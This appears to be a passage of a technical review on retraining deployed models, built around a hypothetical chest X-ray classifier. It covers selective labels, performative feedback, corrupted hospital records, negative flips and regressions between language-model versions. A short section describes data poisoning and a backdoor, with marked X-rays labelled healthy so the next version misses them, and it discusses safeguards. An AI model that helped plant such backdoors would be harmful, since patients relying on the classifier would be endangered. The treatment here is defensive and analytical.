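When the model also learned a little from every case, none of 54 comparisons between retraining policies showed a difference of practical importance, even when one of the policies was never to retrain. Dasari recommends this form of online learning where it is feasible. But the experiments used a simple linear model and supplied the correct answer immediately after each prediction, and neither condition holds for the X-ray network.

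Labels that arrive late may change which retraining policy is best. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) simulated delayed labels and found that a policy that learned when retraining was worthwhile outperformed several simple rules, including a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings. A developer can also choose a milder response than retraining. Like Kolla and colleagues, *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) reserves retraining for severe drift and recommends recalibration otherwise, but only when the drift coincides with a measured loss of reliability.

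Two simulations with emergency department records suggest that how often to retrain a model depends on what the hospital needs from it. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on records from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years. Retraining every six months raised the average to 0.893, and retraining every quarter gave no further improvement (0.892). In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. This gap matters if the hospital adds up the predicted probabilities to plan how many beds it will need.

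Both models predicted whether a patient would be admitted, which a hospital soon learns for every patient. The researchers ran the models on past records, so no doctor had acted on the predictions. The X-ray model in use at hospital B lacks both advantages, because doctors act on its predictions and the hospital does not soon learn the correct answer for every patient.

### Answers that nobody records

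In many settings, a decision determines whether anyone learns the correct answer. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) writes it, for the case of judges who decide on bail, as

Y = 0 or 1 if D = 1, and Y = not observed if D = 0.

D = 1 means the judge releases a defendant, and Y records whether the defendant later returns to court. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in credit, hiring, child welfare and diagnostic testing.

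The X-ray model can create the same problem. In a hypothetical example, 100 patients at a hospital have a collapsed lung and version 1 flags 90 of them. Only flagged patients get a confirming CT scan. A radiologist still looks at the other images but sees no reason to scan the 10 patients the model missed. Later, 2 of them return with worse symptoms and get the correct diagnosis. The hospital's records now contain 92 collapsed lungs, of which the model found 90, so its detection rate appears to be 97.8% instead of 90%. The other 8 cases enter the training data for version 2 labelled "healthy".

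The error also hides a decline. Let s be the true detection rate and r the share of missed cases that surface later. The recorded detection rate is then

s / (s + r(1 − s)).

With s = 0.9 and r = 0.2, the recorded rate is the 97.8% above. If new scanners reduce the true rate to 70%, 30 of every 100 cases are missed, 6 of those surface, and the recorded rate is 70 out of 76, or 92.1%. The true rate has fallen by 20 percentage points but the recorded rate by less than 6, so a developer who monitors the recorded rate might not investigate.

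The hospital could correct the figure if it knew r, but it cannot calculate r from its records because they do not show how many missed cases never surfaced. If the 2 late discoveries were all the missed cases, the true rate is 97.8%. If they were only a tenth of the missed cases, the model missed 20 and the true rate is about 82%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies such ranges formally for the risk of especially large losses, and shows how to calculate the best and worst values compatible with the observed outcomes.

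The same records can make a better model look worse. Suppose version 2 finds the same 90 cases and 5 of the 10 that version 1 missed, including 1 of the 2 that were later discovered. A developer who tests it on the old records will count 91 of 92 collapsed lungs and 4 additional false alarms, which are actually patients with a collapsed lung whose label is wrong.

Medical researchers have found a problem similar to underspecification in models that predict neurological recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody finds out whether the patient could have recovered, so developers must choose how to label such patients. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared models trained with different choices. The models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes but made very different predictions for patients with unknown outcomes, for whom a wrong prediction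 could be fatal.

Retraining can make matters worse without limit, at least in theory. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a very simple case. Each person has a feature x, which is −1 for 90% of people and +1 for the rest, and the correct answer is "yes" for everyone. The model gives the probability of "yes" as

σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)),

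where θ can be any number from 0 to some maximum B. With all the answers available, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives everyone a probability of one half. But suppose the developer deploys a model with θ above 0 and learns the answer only for people whose score θx is at least 0. These are the people with x = +1, and all of them are a "yes", so retraining raises θ to B. If B is large, the new model is almost certain that the other 90% are a "no", and since nobody checks them, further retraining will not correct it.

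The example is contrived, since the model cannot represent the right answer for both groups at once, but it shows that more data of the same kind may not help. Millions more records would still contain only people with x = +1, just as another year of records from hospital B would contain few of the cases that version 1 misses.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A model's correct predictions can also look false when people act on them. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent the deterioration, the records show a patient with dangerous signs who stayed well. This problem would affect a model trained to predict who will need emergency treatment, but not one trained to detect a collapsed lung on an X-ray. The lung has already collapsed when the hospital takes the X-ray, so treatment does not change the correct label for the image.

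Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed what happens when developers retrain on such records. Suppose a drug increases the risk of emergency admission. A first model, trained before anyone used its scores, estimates that risk correctly. Doctors see the scores and take patients off the drug, and fewer of them end up in hospital. If the developer fits a second model to the prescriptions from before the doctors acted and the admissions from afterwards, the drug will seem safer than it is. In their notation, the first score estimates E[Y|X], the average outcome Y for a patient with features X. The second estimates

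E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)],

where do(ρ₀) means that someone has calculated the first score and shown it to the doctors. Replacing the first score with the second removes the very warnings that had lowered the risk.

A hypothetical group of patients shows how this can continue. Of these patients, 60% will deteriorate without treatment and 10% with it. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. The first model predicts a 60% risk for the group, so the doctors treat them and only 10% deteriorate. The retrained model predicts 10%, so the doctors don't treat them and 60% deteriorate. The next version predicts 60% again and the cycle repeats, even though each version accurately describes the data it was trained on.

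The scores can settle if doctors respond to them less strongly. If doctors reduce the risk by 5 points for every 10 points of score, successive versions give scores of 60%, 30%, 45% and 37.5%, and approach 40%. That figure is correct only as long as doctors treat these patients because of it. Anyone who read it as the risk without treatment would underestimate that risk by a third. Liley and colleagues proved a general result for the case where each new score is a smooth function h(ρ) of the old score ρ. If the slope of h at its fixed point is −1 or steeper, the scores normally end up alternating between two values. Their proof assumes that each version exactly fits the latest records and ignores earlier ones, so a developer who pools several years of data would see a weaker effect. But they also show that even when the scores settle, using them generally prevents fewer bad outcomes than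 the available treatment could.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the wider phenomenon its standard definition. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome that it is meant to predict. In ordinary risk, the distribution of cases is fixed. Here it depends on the model in use, so D(θ) stands for the cases that arise when people act on a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the average penalty that a model incurs on the cases it brings about:

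PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z = (x, y) drawn from D(θ).

Retraining on the latest data means choosing

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t).

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ < 1. Here ε limits how far the distribution of cases can move when the parameters change, β limits how quickly the slope of the penalty changes with the data, and γ is the minimum curvature of the penalty as a function of the parameters. Neural networks generally lack that minimum curvature, so the developer of the X-ray model cannot rely on the theorem.

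Their example of a biased coin shows why stable and optimal models differ. A feature x is −1 or +1, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θx, and the true probability is 0.5 + μx + εθx. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. The first model, trained on data that no model had influenced, has θ = 0.2. Retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. When x = +1, this stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. But the performative risk is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, where the model predicts 83% and the true figure is 77%. The exaggerated prediction pushes the outcomes towards certainty, which makes them easier to predict. A hospital should not want this, because a model could reduce its errors in the same way by making sick patients more likely to die.

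Recent work has made convergence seem more likely. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proved that suitably regularised retraining, in which a penalty keeps the parameters small, can settle even when the model's influence on outcomes is very large, provided that the data contain a "stable signal", a relation that persists whatever the model does. This helps to explain why real systems that retrain on their own effects do not usually become unstable. The result is less reassuring about safety, because the scores in the example above also settled, at 40% for patients whose untreated risk was 60%.

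### Feedback in hospital records

Users who copy a model's answers create another kind of bad label. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes automation bias, which leads clinicians to defer to an algorithm even when their own judgment would have been correct. If radiologists at hospital B see the model's output before writing their reports, some reports will repeat its mistakes. The developer might then find high agreement between the model and the reports, and train version 2 on the reports as if they were independent. User ratings are no safer as a substitute for correct answers, as OpenAI discovered with an update to its GPT-4o chatbot in 2025.

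Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated the extreme case in which people always follow the model. They used about 31,000 patient records from intensive care to predict death within 48 hours. They trained models on the earliest three years of data, then updated them every year and tested them on the following year's patients. Whenever a model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the patient's label to "died", as if doctors had stopped trying to save the patient. Later versions learned from these labels.

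The damage depended heavily on the type of model. When the initial false alarm rate was 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a logistic regression because it could fit the false labels more closely. The network would have been the better choice if the labels had stayed clean and enough data had arrived. A deteriorating model can appear stable or even improving when it is measured against the corrupted labels.

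Adam and colleagues also tried to remove the bad labels automatically. On credit data, none of the three methods they compared identified them better than chance. Such methods flag examples that fit poorly with the rest, but these errors follow a pattern that the model has already learned. Keeping the original training data, which predated the model, helped. Frequent updates did more harm when the developers trained only on recent records.

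In the X-ray example, the error runs in the opposite direction, because a confirming scan corrects false alarms but missed cases are falsely labelled as healthy. Adam and colleagues note that their results apply in the same way if misses corrupt the labels. The effect would be smaller, since 8 false labels among thousands of healthy patients is far less than a fifth. But only 92 collapsed lungs are recorded, so the 8 could matter a great deal for the kinds of image that version 1 already performs poorly on.

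Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated successful treatment using data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive care records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death, setting the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths. They changed some of the correctly predicted deaths in the next period to survivals, as if doctors had prevented them, then retrained the model and repeated the process. When they changed only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, from 0.44 to 0.27.

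Another experiment used a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. Preventing kidney injuries also changed later outcomes, and a new model for predicting death was then trained on these records. Its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when 5% of the kidney warnings succeeded, and to 0.54 when half did. A hospital that uses one model can therefore damage the training data for another that it has not yet built. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the published version, in which two models used at the same time also reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

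The losses after retraining seem too large for the number of prevented deaths. Average specificity over all the retrainings fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when doctors prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, and only a little further, to 0.41, when they prevented 50%. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe. This share stayed the same however many deaths the doctors prevented, and the added deaths may account for much of the decline at the lowest rate of prevention.

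A study of a model in use found a much smaller effect. CHARTwatch has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and reviewed patient charts after 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. The researchers then simulated retraining, using the alerts to choose realistic settings. They judged that the setting closest to what they had observed was the one in which 10% of correct alerts prevented a bad outcome. For CHARTwatch, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time.

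This is better evidence about the size of the problem, because Colacci and colleagues measured how doctors responded instead of assuming it. But it comes from 100 alerts at one hospital, and the retraining was simulated. The problem would also be larger for a more effective model. If CHARTwatch came to prevent half of the outcomes it predicted, its records would be much worse training data.

### Deliberate poisoning

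Anyone who can add or change operational data can try to influence the next version of a model. Security researchers call this data poisoning. An attacker may want to make the model less accurate, which good tests are likely to reveal. A backdoor, a hidden rule that applies only to certain inputs, is harder to detect. For example, an attacker could add a small mark to some X-rays of collapsed lungs and label them "healthy". Version 2 might then miss any collapsed lung on an image with that mark, yet perform as well as before on ordinary test images. New poisoned data cannot affect a locked model until the developer retrains it, which leaves time for checks that a model learning during use does not allow.

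Poisoning is meant to affect the next model, but people can also distort its training data when they only want a better decision from the current one. Valdrighi and colleagues include in their framework the case of a loan applicant who may change details on an application to get approved without becoming any more likely to repay. The false details still end up in the next model's training data.

Some precautions are straightforward. A hospital can restrict who may change labels, and the developer can record where each example came from and limit how many examples any one source contributes. Diethe and colleagues included such logs in their design so that engineers could trace a decision back to its causes and restore an earlier model. The developer should also keep a test set that nobody can alter through normal use of the model. These measures take time, and the limits on each source can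 exclude genuine data from a hospital with unusual patients. Automatic filters protect poorly against false labels that follow a consistent pattern, as a competent attacker's would. The difficulties that Adam and colleagues had with accidental errors are discouraging, since nobody had designed those errors to escape detection.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to check a random sample of the patients the model did not flag. Suppose the 100 collapsed lungs occurred among 2,000 patients, and version 1 flagged 200 of these patients. The other 1,800 include the 10 missed cases. If the hospital gives a CT scan to a random tenth of the 1,800, it will find one missed case on average, with about a 35% chance of finding none. To find half of the missed cases, it would have to scan 900 patients, nearly all of them healthy, and expose them to unnecessary radiation.

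The hospital can use the scans more efficiently by choosing more of the doubtful cases, for example half of the patients whose scores were just below the alarm threshold and one in fifty of the rest. The developer would then count each missed case from the first group as two and each one from the second group as fifty. The estimate would be right on average, but a single missed case found in the second group would change it greatly. *Hidden Tails* ranks the outcomes that are worth revealing by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. A cheaper audit would have several radiologists reread a sample of the X-rays without seeing the model's output, but they could overlook the same faint signs, and the audit would then confirm the mistake. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert judgments for cardiac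 arrest patients whose outcome nobody could observe, and evaluates these judgments separately from known outcomes because they are only informed guesses.

For models that predict future events, Liley and colleagues suggest calculating no score for a random group of patients. The model cannot influence these patients' treatment, so their outcomes show the risk without it. This is ethically difficult because these patients lose any benefit from the model. If one correct alert in ten prevents a patient's deterioration, a rough estimate from the CHARTwatch study, withholding 200 correct alerts would leave about 20 people to deteriorate who could have stayed well. A hospital can defend this more easily when it does not know whether a model helps, but by the time it wants to update a successful model, it usually has some evidence that the model helps.

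A held-out group would also be less useful at hospital B. Without the model, radiologists would decide whom to scan, and the hospital would not learn about the collapsed lungs they overlooked, just as it does not learn about those the model overlooks.

Another remedy is to record how each prediction affected care. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's advice that health systems should promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. A note that a doctor acted on an alert does not show what the doctor would have done without it. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend asking clinicians for their opinion before and immediately after they see the prediction, but only for a random fraction of patients, because asking interrupts clinical work.

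Developers can use these records to exclude patients whose outcome the model may have changed. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, dropping every patient whom the model had flagged was the best defence on the intensive care data. Colacci and colleagues tried removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, and concluded that it may help. Vaid and colleagues found that excluding affected patients did not restore specificity after retraining. Exclusion can also make a different problem worse. In the X-ray example, it would remove the 90 collapsed lungs that a scan had confirmed and keep the 8 with false labels.

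Causal correction keeps all the patients and estimates what their records would have contained without the model's influence. One approach gives more weight to patients who were unlikely to receive a scan but did. If doctors scanned one in ten patients of a certain kind, each of those scanned counts for ten. This works only if the records include everything that affected the doctors' choice, which nobody can fully check. It also fails if the hospital never scans unflagged patients, because the developer then has no scanned patients from that group to give extra weight. Liley and colleagues add that unless developers observe patients more frequently, they will often struggle to tell whether a model seems inaccurate because of drift or because doctors acted on it.

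Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that needs weaker assumptions. For each person without a known answer, the developer states a lowest and highest plausible probability of "yes", then trains the model against a penalty that allows for the worst case in that range. They proved a limit on how far one retraining can stray from the result with all answers known. For a common type of linear model, it is

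(R/γ) · E[(1 − O)(u − l)],

where O is 1 if someone observed the answer and 0 otherwise, u and l are the ends of the range, R is the maximum size of the inputs, and γ is again the curvature. The error is therefore small if few answers are missing or if the ranges are narrow. In simulated lending, the method came close to the results of retraining with every answer available. A range from 0 to 1 is always valid but tells the developer nothing about the missing patients. To justify a narrower one at hospital B, someone would have to scan at least a few patients whom the model had rated as healthy.

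## Updates that improve the average and break particular cases

Suppose the developer has obtained reliable labels from hospital B and trained version 2. In a test on 1,000 X-rays (all figures in this example are invented), version 1 is right about 900 images and version 2 about 920. The rise in accuracy from 90% to 92% seems to support releasing version 2, which corrects 60 of version 1's errors but also gets 40 images wrong that version 1 got right.

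### Counting what an update breaks

A regression is a loss, after an update, of something the earlier version did correctly. Each of the 40 images is a negative flip, a single case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The 60 corrections are positive flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as

NFR = (cases where the old version is right and the new one wrong) / (all test cases).

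The negative flip rate here is 40/1,000, or 4%. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, 6% − 4% = 2 points, so accuracy alone cannot show how many cases an update has broken. Version 2 would also have reached 92% with 20 corrections and no negative flips, or with 100 corrections and 80 negative flips.

Backward compatibility is the extent to which a new version keeps the correct behaviour of the old one. A common score for it is

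C = (cases where both versions are right) / (cases where the old version is right),

which gives 860/900, or 95.6%. Some researchers divide the negative flips by the old version's correct answers too, and would report a rate of 4.4% for this update. The two conventions differ little here, but they diverge when the old model was often wrong.

All of these measures count every error equally. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images show collapsed lungs, and version 1 found 90 of them but also raised 90 false alarms. Version 2 could clear 60 of the false alarms but miss 40 of the collapsed lungs that version 1 found. Its accuracy would still be 92%, but the detection rate would drop from 90% to 50%. If the 40 flips were instead healthy lungs that version 2 wrongly flagged, radiologists would only lose some time. The developer should therefore count flips separately for collapsed and healthy lungs, and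 for each hospital.

An update can also introduce errors that don't appear as flips on the original test images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes negative flips in robustness. For instance, both versions might classify an X-ray correctly, but version 2 might misclassify a slightly altered copy that version 1 still classifies correctly.

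### Why retraining causes flips

Training reduces the average penalty for errors, regardless of which cases the remaining errors fall on. Yan and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the first network was right and the second wrong on half of those images, replacing the first with the second would mean a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a network from 2012, with a far more accurate modern one broke 3% of cases.

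Adding new data causes more negative flips, even if the developer keeps all the old data. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that the usual procedure, retraining on old and new examples together, led to a high negative flip rate.

Fine-tuning on new data alone is riskier because it can cause catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a crude model measures the brightness of one region of the X-ray and raises an alarm above a threshold. At hospital A, healthy lungs measure 0.4 and collapsed lungs 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. Hospital B's scanners produce brighter images, in which healthy lungs measure 0.7 and collapsed lungs 0.9, so the old threshold flags every patient there. Fine-tuning on hospital B's images moves the threshold to 0.8, which separates the two groups at hospital B but misses every collapsed lung at hospital A. Nothing in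 the training penalized these misses, because none of its examples came from hospital A.

Adding hospital A's images back would expose the conflict, but no single threshold could resolve it, because healthy lungs at hospital B are brighter than collapsed lungs at hospital A. The model would also need to tell the scanners apart, which a large neural network can usually learn to do if its training data include images from both.

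### Retraining at a new hospital

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined 567 approvals of AI devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to see how often manufacturers retrain medical models on new data. Most of the approvals came from the FDA's list of October 2022, and the latest was from July 2023. Manufacturers bring most such devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. The paper counted an approval as an update if the existing product was also an AI device, came from the same manufacturer and had the same classification code. By this count, the 567 approvals covered 416 distinct devices.

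Manufacturers had updated 101 of the devices at least once, but reported retraining on new data for only six. For three of those six, the public documents did not give the amount of new data. For one of these, the only description was that "the algorithm was retrained on a larger database". The true number of retrained devices may be higher, since about twenty others had received unspecified improvements. The count ends in mid-2023. The most common change, in 55 devices, was an additional prediction task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. Wu and colleagues suspect that new features pay better than retraining, which at the time usually required a new submission to the FDA.

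They also tested what retraining might achieve, using models that detect collapsed lungs. They measured performance by AUC, the share of sick-healthy patient pairs in which the model gives the sick patient the higher score. Two sick and three healthy patients make six pairs, so a model that ranks five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on where a hospital sets the alarm threshold.

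Wu and colleagues trained models on X-rays from Stanford Health Care, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. For each hospital they trained five copies of the same network from different random seeds and averaged the outputs. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 images from one of the other hospitals and tested it at both hospitals.

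| Trained at | Fine-tuned at | AUC at the new hospital | AUC at the original hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

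Wu and colleagues report that, before fine-tuning, models lost up to 0.18 AUC at a new hospital, though their results for the NIH model at Beth Israel imply a loss of about 0.2. Fine-tuning improved performance at the new hospital in all six cases, by 0.075 on average and by more than 0.23 in the largest case. At the original hospital, performance fell by 0.176 on average, and the model with the largest drop, 0.268, ended up not much better than chance. The loss exceeded the gain in five of the six cases.

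This is strong evidence that naive fine-tuning can ruin a model for its original patients, but a careful developer would probably see less harm. Wu and colleagues adjusted all the parameters for a fixed number of steps, without tuning the procedure or including images from the original hospital. They acknowledge that freezing some layers or mixing the training data could change the result. Some of the gains are also uncertain, because networks that differed only in their seed varied by up to 0.056 AUC, which is larger than three of the six improvements, although averaging five networks reduces this noise.

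Wu and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider letting manufacturers validate several site-specific models under one device approval. This would allow each hospital to have a separate model, the idea raised earlier.

### Training a model to keep its correct answers

If one model has to serve both hospitals, the obvious defence against forgetting is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data so that errors on hospital A's cases still count during training. Replay requires storage and computing time, and the developer needs permission to keep the old patients' images. If the model is too simple to handle both hospitals, it will also lose some accuracy at one of them. Replay does not stop negative flips on individual cases either, as the experiments with pooled data showed.

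Distillation targets individual cases more directly. The developer trains the new model to imitate the old model's outputs as well as to predict the correct labels. Ordinary distillation also teaches the new model the old one's mistakes, so Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which puts more weight on cases that the old model got right. It adds to the usual training penalty the sum over all training examples of

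[α + β · 1(old model right)] · D(new output, old output).

D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and 1(old model right) is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. With α = 0, the new model imitates only the old model's correct answers.

Another method is to use ensembles, groups of networks trained from different random starts whose outputs the developer averages. Averaging cancels much of the random variation that makes two networks err on different cases. Yan and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by training a network of the same design twice:

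| Method | Error rate of new version | Negative flip rate | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% | 12 million |
| Extra weight on cases the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 12 million |
| Ensembles for both versions | 25.98% | 1.70% | 187 million |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. On photographs of plants and animals, it reduced negative flips about as well but raised the error rate by 0.7 points. Giving more weight to the cases that the old model got right was unreliable, because on those photographs it increased the negative flip rate from 7.8% to 11.1%. Ensembles also improved accuracy, but they used about 16 times as many parameters, and the old version must already be an ensemble.

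In these tests both versions learned from the same data, so there was little benefit in letting the new one differ from the old. Imitation can do more harm when the update has a specific purpose. A version 2 that stays close to version 1 may keep some of version 1's errors at hospital B. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses updates that add categories to a model, for example if version 2 also had to recognise pneumonia. It combines distillation with an adjustment that protects the old categories, and reports far fewer negative flips at competitive accuracy. However, the developer has to train an additional reference model on all categories.

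Weight interpolation is simpler. The developer takes a weighted average of the old and new parameters,

θ = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new,

where α = 0 restores the old model, with no flips and no improvement, and α = 1 gives the new one. The developer can test several values in between and choose a compromise. None of these methods comes with a guarantee, such as a certified limit on forgetting, so the developer still has to count the flips that remain.

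### Regressions between versions of language models

Companies that build products on a language model often have to change versions when the supplier retires the old one. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in updates within several model families, and more of them when the new version was only slightly better. It proposed training a small add-on network for compatibility with the old version, which reduced the flips and kept most of the update's gains.

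Broken cases are harder to count in language models because these models usually choose their words partly at random. A model may answer the same question correctly six times out of ten, so a change in a single answer after an update may be due to chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each of 2,000 exam questions ten times and applied a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has really changed. Between Llama 3 and 3.1, two small open models from Meta, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Performance reliably improved on 11.0% of questions and reliably deteriorated on 10.3%. It got worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology. Comparing single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise.

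Part of this is regression toward the mean, since a question that the old version always answered correctly can only stay the same or get worse. Cacioli also checked how many changes would appear if the version labels were shuffled at random. Llama's improvements and deteriorations both exceeded that number, but the deteriorations from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 did not.

The evidence on more capable models is better. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked each of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if the chance of a correct answer moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose by 2.3 points in graduate-level knowledge, 7.3 in olympiad mathematics and 1.9 in following instructions. Yet GPT-5.5 was reliably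 worse on 5.0%, 6.0% and 8.3% of the questions in these areas, respectively. Shuffling the labels produced almost no such changes. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still made mistakes, so the rates would be lower for tasks that every version handles easily.

They also found that the size of a regression can depend on how strictly the output's format is checked. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading but by only 0.04 when the grader tolerated differences in format. A person might not notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

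Flip rates vary widely between updates. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared language models' judgments of how well a text answers a search query with human grades. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash broke 2.3% of the judgments, and moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini broke 28.0%. The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct judgments, but accuracy fell by about 21 points, which is possible only if it is a share of all judgments. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong almost half of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had got right. When the models instead graded each text against a list of questions, the same update broke only 11.5% of judgments, and average accuracy rose slightly. A flip rate measured for one use of a model may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another use.

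Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested signals that might predict which answers an update will break, such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' outputs. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates. For one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence separated broken answers from preserved ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 when the test was limited to questions the old model had answered correctly. A company rarely knows in operation which of the old model's answers were correct, and without that knowledge the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

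Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one case this recovered 40% of the broken mathematics answers, but it also discarded correct new answers. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points (about three problems) on a programming test with 164 problems.

### Users who have learned the old version

Negative flips do extra harm when people have learned where the old model was reliable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) demonstrated this in experiments where workers labelled objects as defective or not with the help of an AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's recommendation, which was initially right 80% of the time, or work out the answer themselves, which took longer but was always correct. With experience they learned which kinds of object Marvin got wrong.

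Bansal and colleagues then updated Marvin. Updates that introduced no new kinds of error improved the joint performance of worker and AI, but incompatible updates, which did introduce them, made it worse even though Marvin had become more accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that Marvin is wrong about 20 objects in 100, all of them blue. A worker who notices this checks the blue objects and makes no mistakes. After an update, Marvin is wrong about only 10 objects, all of them red. The worker keeps checking the blue ones and accepts 10 wrong answers.

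The task was artificial, and its error patterns were simpler than those of an X-ray model. Bansal and colleagues found that workers learned a pattern more easily if it involved few features and no randomness. A radiologist may have only a vague idea of when version 1 fails, which leaves less knowledge for an update to invalidate. But radiologists who know that version 1 reliably detects large collapses could wrongly rely on version 2 if it starts to miss some of them.

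Hatherley describes a related problem, update opacity, in which expert users cannot tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. One objection is that this concern holds models to a higher standard than people, since doctors also change their minds and medical guidelines change without every reader knowing why. Hatherley replies that a doctor can answer questions about the change, and that a single model can affect far more decisions than one doctor can. The usual tools for explaining a model don't help much, because they describe only one version. Tools could be developed to compare two versions, but their explanations would be approximate and might mislead users.

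Telling users about every change is not a good answer either, because they would soon stop reading. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose disclosing only changes above a threshold. The provider first decides which properties of the system matter, such as accuracy, robustness and performance for particular groups, and measures them at each update. If m(t₀) is the list of measurements at deployment and m(tᵢ) the list after update i, the provider informs users when

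Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε.

Δ measures the distance between the lists, for example as the sum of the absolute differences, and ε is the threshold. The rule applies to updates that keep the system within its approved range of performance. Larger changes require a new assessment or a return to the old version.

In one proposal's example, a system helps doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. The provider retrains the model after a change to the CT scanners. Its overall performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Under the proposal, doctors would see a short notice in the software that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, and auditors would get a full record.

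The proposal depends heavily on the choice of measurements. If the X-ray developer measured only overall accuracy, Δ would be 0.02 for version 2. With a threshold of 0.05, users would not be notified, even if the detection rate had fallen to 50%. Including the detection rate would raise Δ to 0.42. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that there is no general method for choosing the measurements or the threshold, and they have not yet tested whether such notices help users.

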